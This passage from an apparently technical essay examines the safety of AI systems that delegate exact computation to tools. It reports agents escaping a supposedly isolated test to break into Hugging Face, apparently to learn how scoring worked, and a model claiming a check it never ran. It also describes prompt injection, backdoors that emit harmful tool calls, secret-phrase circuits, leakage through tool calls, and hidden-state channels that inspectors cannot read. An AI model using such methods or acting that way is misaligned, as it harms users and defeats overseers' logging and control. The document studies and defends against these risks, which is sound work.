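Both methods nevertheless put exact computation back inside the network, contrary to the safety argument for keeping it outside. Sah's compiler can also produce a circuit for the parity of five bits, and the story generator finds earlier text with a simple hash built from parities. Neither calculation produces a tool call that could be logged.

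The same technique could help an attacker. Sah reports that the arithmetic and logic circuits had no effect on 11,134 inputs outside their intended use, but they respond reliably to inputs of the right form. A planted circuit that checks whether the input matches a secret phrase would need both properties. An inspector who has the original model would immediately notice the extra numbers in each layer, but a customer who receives only the finished model would have nothing to compare it with.

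## Security studies of the tool interface

A system can log every call to a tool that runs outside the network, which isn't possible with a calculator compiled into the weights. But the log only helps if someone can tell from it whether the system did the right thing.

### Four things to check

A correct answer depends on the tool's code, the tool's result, the model's request and the model's use of the result. Any one of them can fail while the others are fine:

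| What to check | How it can fail in the file check | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's code | The program computes SHA-256 wrongly for some files | Read the code and test it on published examples |
| The tool's result | Something changes "no match" to "match" before the model receives it | Run the program again on another computer |
| The model's request | The model hashes the wrong file or miscopies the published value | Compare the call with what the user asked for |
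| The model's use of the result | The model receives "no match" and reports "match" | Compare the message with the result |

A correct program on a sound computer is enough for the first two rows. The other two depend on the learned component, so improving the tool can't fix them. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) trace wrong outputs to the input, the context or the tool itself, and note that with conventional programs most errors come from the input. A badly formed call usually produces an error message, but a well-formed call with the wrong content can produce a normal-looking answer.

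For the file check, simple software could also verify the last two rows. It could compare the 64 characters in the call with those in the user's message and display the program's result next to the assistant's reply. This works because there is only one right request and one right report. If a user asks whether a contractor has overcharged them, a checker would first have to work out which sums matter, and designers left that kind of judgment to the model.

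### How much an interface can carry

An interface that accepts one of N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits per call. By this measure, common interfaces differ enormously:

| Interface | Most the model can send per call | Most it can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no query from a list of 16 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| One of four operations on two whole numbers of up to 15 digits | About 102 bits | About 100 bits, for a product |
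| Program of 200 tokens | About 3,300 bits | Whatever length of output the system allows |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 16.6 bits per token. Its figure is an upper bound, because most sequences of tokens aren't working programs. Together, 33 calculator calls can carry as much information as one program.

The capacity of a tool call limits how much a model can leak through it. A random 20-character phrase contains about 131 bits, so leaking it would take two calculator calls, but one program could hold 25 copies.

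Capacity is a poor guide to computing power, though, because the function the tool computes matters more than the length of the message. As the earlier backdoor example showed, a one-bit reply is enough to give a low-degree model an exact test for a secret phrase. A calculator computes only the functions its designers chose, while an interpreter runs programs that the model writes. A program can load a hashing library in one line, or implement the algorithm if the library is missing. It can compare strings exactly, decrypt a message, repeat a step a million times and save the results for the next call. With enough memory, it can even run another neural network.

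If designers keep exact computation out of the weights but attach an unrestricted interpreter, the system as a whole can still do all of that computation. The design does help inspectors, because programs are much easier to read than weights, although reading them is slow.

### Instructions planted in tool results

An assistant that reads email and web pages receives text from strangers through its tools. Language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data, so a stranger can plant text that redirects the assistant. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can happen even when a search tool works perfectly, since the tool is meant to return the page unchanged.

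Much of the research builds on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 629 test cases that pair a task with an attacker's goal. In 2024, attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the tools' results.

Newer models are still vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AutoDojo* (2026) lists success rates of 50.4% and 34.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without defences.

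These rates depend heavily on the attacks and the tasks, so they don't form a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8.5% in the competition but 24.6% in another test this year. A low rate can also be misleading, because an attacker who can send one email can send hundreds. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds.

Tools for exact computation mostly avoid the risk of planted instructions. A file check returns one bit and a calculator returns a number, and neither output can contain a written instruction. The risk comes from tools that return free text, such as search engines, mailboxes and many databases, and from interpreters running programs that print the contents of a file. A design that delegated only hashing and arithmetic, through narrow interfaces, would face little risk.

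### Wrong results

Such a design would still be exposed to wrong numbers, whether from a bug or from tampering. A model that noticed them would provide some protection. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this by intercepting tool results and replacing the answer with a plausible wrong one. They measured how often 14 models passed it on, both overall and on questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool:

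| Tool | Wrong result accepted | Accepted when the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In the interpreter test, the models evaluated 300 arithmetic expressions. Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided every number the interpreter printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in about half the problems. Muse Glimmer accepted 4.9% of the wrong results, while GPT-5.4 nano accepted 60.4%, even though it solved 93.6% of the problems on its own. The average acceptance rate was still 24.5% when the factor was between about 2 and 100.

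Whether the models accepted a wrong number depended more on how it was presented than on its size. Six of the models accepted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the interpreter, but only 1.8% when the same output appeared as information from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the label "tool output" may not explain the whole gap.

When two Qwen models accepted a wrong number from the interpreter, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 88% of the time and contained the correct value at least 64% of the time. Yet across the search and interpreter tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated wrong content included a warning to the user. In three models, a weighted sum of internal values separated right from wrong interpreter results almost perfectly, which fits the claim that judgment can be simple once the right features exist.

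However, those features probably depend on the model's own arithmetic, so the result counts against the safety argument. If delegation removed arithmetic from the learned component, the model could no longer notice a wrong sum unless the result was absurd, such as a negative age.

Telling models to be careful helps a little. When Yang and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results with further calls, the acceptance rate for the interpreter fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, with no loss of accuracy when the results were right. In an older test with a broken calculator, Sun and colleagues found that a short warning about possible errors raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 46% to 81%. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports only modest gains from sceptical prompts, and finds that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than no results.

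Forcing a second look seems to work better than offering one. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, corrupted one result in each of 31 mathematics problems:

| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory review before the final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
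| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Without corruption, Sonnet scored 100% under every policy, while Haiku scored 100% under the first two and about 97% under the optional ones. Both models usually skipped the optional checkers, calling the fresh copy in 7 of 54 trials and the different calculation in 19 of 55. The compulsory review looks perfect partly because the test was easy. The problems were simple enough to redo without the tool, and the fault affected only one call, so a model could get the right answer by repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 trials with compulsory review. A tool with a permanent bug would have given the same wrong answer again.

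Conventional software can require a second check of exact computations without involving the model. For example, it can run two independently written hashing programs and stop if they disagree. This adds a few milliseconds and works however simple the learned component is.

A correct result can also mislead a model that takes it to prove more than it does. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the locations in some records couldn't all be right, but none of eleven models objected. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that checked only the times, and reported that everything was in order. In another case, a model said it had run a check when it hadn't called any tool. A model could also read too much into the file check. A match shows that the file is the one the website describes, but an attacker who controls the website can make a malicious file match.

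### Harmful actions in well-formed calls

The tool calls a model sends out can also do direct damage. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two openly available models. When triggered, the models produced a harmful but valid tool call in up to 96.2% of cases, yet they kept their normal coding ability. Software that checks only the format of a call would let such calls through.

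The harm a hidden behaviour can do depends on what the tools are allowed to do. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that security analysts should therefore examine the whole system, including the model's memory, tools and passwords. A model that passes every test in a chat window may behave differently once it has tools, because the trigger might be a file it could not receive there. A backdoor can also be outside the weights, for instance in a stored memory or a plugin, where even proving that the model has low degree would not reveal it.

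Models can behave dangerously even if nobody planted the behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. An attack like this requires the ability to run programs and reach other computers. A calculator that takes a sum and returns a number gives a model neither ability, however capable or badly behaved the model is.

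### Fixed schemas and small tool lists

The simplest defence is to limit what a model can request. A schema defines which fields a call has and which values each field accepts. For the file check, it might allow one file from the user's downloads folder and one string of 64 hexadecimal characters. Surrounding software could also copy both from the user's request, leaving the model to decide only whether to run the check. That would cut the model's request from hundreds of bits to one and prevent copying errors.

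If one field in a tool's schema accepts any command, the schema permits everything the computer can do. Most coding agents work this way. A short list of narrow tools avoids this but is less flexible than an interpreter.

Even narrow tools can be dangerous in combination. A tool that reads private notes and a tool that sends email are each reasonable alone, but together they can leak the notes even when every call satisfies its schema. To prevent this, the system has to track where data came from and where it is going.

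### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL is a design that does this. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to give the tools to one model and the untrusted text to another, and it works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. It never reads what the tools return.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores tool results in variables that the planning model can't read.
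3. When the program needs to make sense of some text, such as finding a date in an email, it passes the text to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records which data each value came from. Before each call it applies the operator's rules, such as a ban on emailing private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be emailed to Ana, but someone has planted an instruction in the notes to send them to a stranger as well. The instruction may cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary, but that model can't send anything, and the program sends only one email, to Ana.

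The main drawback is that the planner has to write code to handle each result before seeing it, so it needs an exact description of the format in advance. Unlike an ordinary agent, it can't change its approach when a result is unexpected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. They used CaMeL for each agent and added full format descriptions to every tool. Across five models, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points.

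The protection was substantial. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model, without any of the optional rules from the fourth step:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
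| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero without CaMeL may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak for it. Participants in large competitions have successfully attacked every leading model tested.

The few attacks that got through CaMeL exploited the boundary between agents. One agent treats a web page as untrusted data, but if it includes part of the page in a message to a second agent, the second agent's planner reads that message as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that securing every agent separately doesn't secure the system if any tool returns untrusted data and agents can include tool results in their requests to each other.

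Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and attached data. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The stricter rule lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

In the mathematics of tools, removing feedback was the only restriction that made a limit on degree cover everything the model writes. Multi-CaMeL largely removes feedback for the planners, whose text depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Its total loss of about 25 points, or 14 for the strongest models, is therefore a rough estimate of what designers would give up by removing feedback. The estimate is rough because the quarantined models still read results, and a design without them would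 lose more.

CaMeL leaves two gaps that a backdoor could exploit. First, tool results can still decide which branch of the program runs. If the program installs a file after a match and deletes it otherwise, anyone who can falsify the match can choose which happens, so a backdoor that needs to control only one bit would still work. Second, CaMeL trusts the planner. If the planner's weights contain a backdoor that reacts to a phrase in the user's request, the interpreter will run the resulting program unless the operator's rules forbid it. But a trigger in a web page would reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools.

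### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage that any program the system runs can do. Matsuoka points out that a model on a computer with no network connection can't send data anywhere by itself, whatever its weights contain. He recommends that software outside the model's control approve consequential actions. He also recommends storing backups where the agent's passwords don't work, since otherwise a single fault could destroy both the data and the backups.

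Exact computation is unusually easy to isolate. A calculator needs no access to files or the network, and a hashing program only needs permission to read one file and return 256 bits. Coding agents are much harder to isolate because they have to edit files, install packages and often look things up online, and each permission increases the harm a bad program can do. The Hugging Face attack came from agents that were supposed to be isolated, so operators also need to test the isolation against a model that is trying to escape it.

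### Proofs of correct computation

When a tool runs on someone else's computer, the user may have no reason to trust the result. In verifiable computing, the remote computer receives an input x, computes y = f(x) and returns y with a cryptographic proof that it is correct. A short program checks the proof without repeating the computation, and a dishonest operator can't feasibly produce a proof of a false result that passes the check.

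*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) notes that making the proof can take more resources than the computation itself, and that a single server can typically handle only about 100 million gates, or elementary operations. Hashing a one-megabyte file with SHA-256 takes about a million rounds, which leaves about 95 gates per round. Each round includes seven additions of 32-bit numbers, so even this small file would probably exceed the limit.

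Most of these proofs also require exact arithmetic, so they work well for calculators and hashing programs but poorly for the rounded arithmetic of neural networks. In a hybrid design, they would therefore be more practical for the tools, which are already the easiest part to check, than for the learned component.

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe two methods that require less computation. In optimistic verification, the remote computer publishes a hash that commits it to all its intermediate results, and everyone accepts the answer unless a challenger objects. The two sides then search for the first step on which they disagree, and a referee repeats only that step. If each comparison halves the disputed stretch, a dispute over a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. However, the period for objections often lasts several days. In the other method, several computers do the same work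 and their answers are combined, but this fails if most of the computers are dishonest.

For the file check, the user can hash the file again on a second computer. A proof is worth producing only when repeating the computation is impractical, for example because it is very large or the input is private.

None of these methods shows that the computation was the right one to request. A proof that y is the SHA-256 hash of x is still valid if the model sent the wrong file, or if the user needed a signature check instead. The proof also does not control what the model then tells the user.

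### Interfaces that pass hidden states

All these defences rely on the interface carrying text or some other readable message. In *The Bicameral Model*, Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) built an interface that mostly carries hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers. It connects two copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The primary model answers the user, and the auxiliary model operates a calculator.

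Both models produce tokens in step. At every token, a small trained network translates the primary model's hidden state and mixes it into the auxiliary model's, and another does the same in reverse. A gate between 0 and 1 sets the strength:

new state = (1 − gate) × receiver's state + gate × translated state

At 0 the receiver ignores the other model, and at 1 the translated state replaces the receiver's own state. If the user asks for 4 × 3, the auxiliary model writes a calculator call and receives 12 as text. The primary model then writes "12", although the text it reads contains neither the call nor the result.

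Flamant and colleagues trained only the connection, about 16 million parameters, and left both models unchanged. They tried 890 ways of connecting the layers, and the best raised arithmetic accuracy from 36.2% to 96.5%. The same connection without the auxiliary calculator model reached 48.0%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 49.6% to 39.1%, probably because the incoming signals disrupted reasoning that the model already did well. Running two models at once can also double the computation required.

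When the experiment used two larger models and a code interpreter instead of the calculator, the auxiliary model wrote programs for specific mathematics problems without receiving their text. An inspector could read the program but not the message that prompted it, which was a stream of hidden states. If the program didn't match the user's problem, the cause would be somewhere in those hidden states, whereas a text message might contain a visible error, such as a number that the first model copied wrongly.

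That stream can carry far more information than text. The hidden state of this small Qwen model has 896 numbers, or about 14,300 bits at 16 bits each, compared with about 17 bits for a token of text. Much of this capacity may be redundant, but the hidden state for one token could in principle carry more than four 200-token programs. Vector database queries raise the same problem, although they at least return a readable entry.

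An inspector can tell from the gate's value when the models communicate and how strongly, but not what they communicate. In one multi-step problem, the signal back to the primary model stayed near zero until the calculator returned its result, and then it jumped.

The calculator's interface is still narrow and readable, so people can still check its code and results. But that interface no longer limits what the two models pass to each other. For the safety argument, the two models and their connection have to count as one learned component, and inspectors would have to analyse all of it. Designers could restrict the connection to a short list of known symbols that people could log and read, but that would make it a text interface again.
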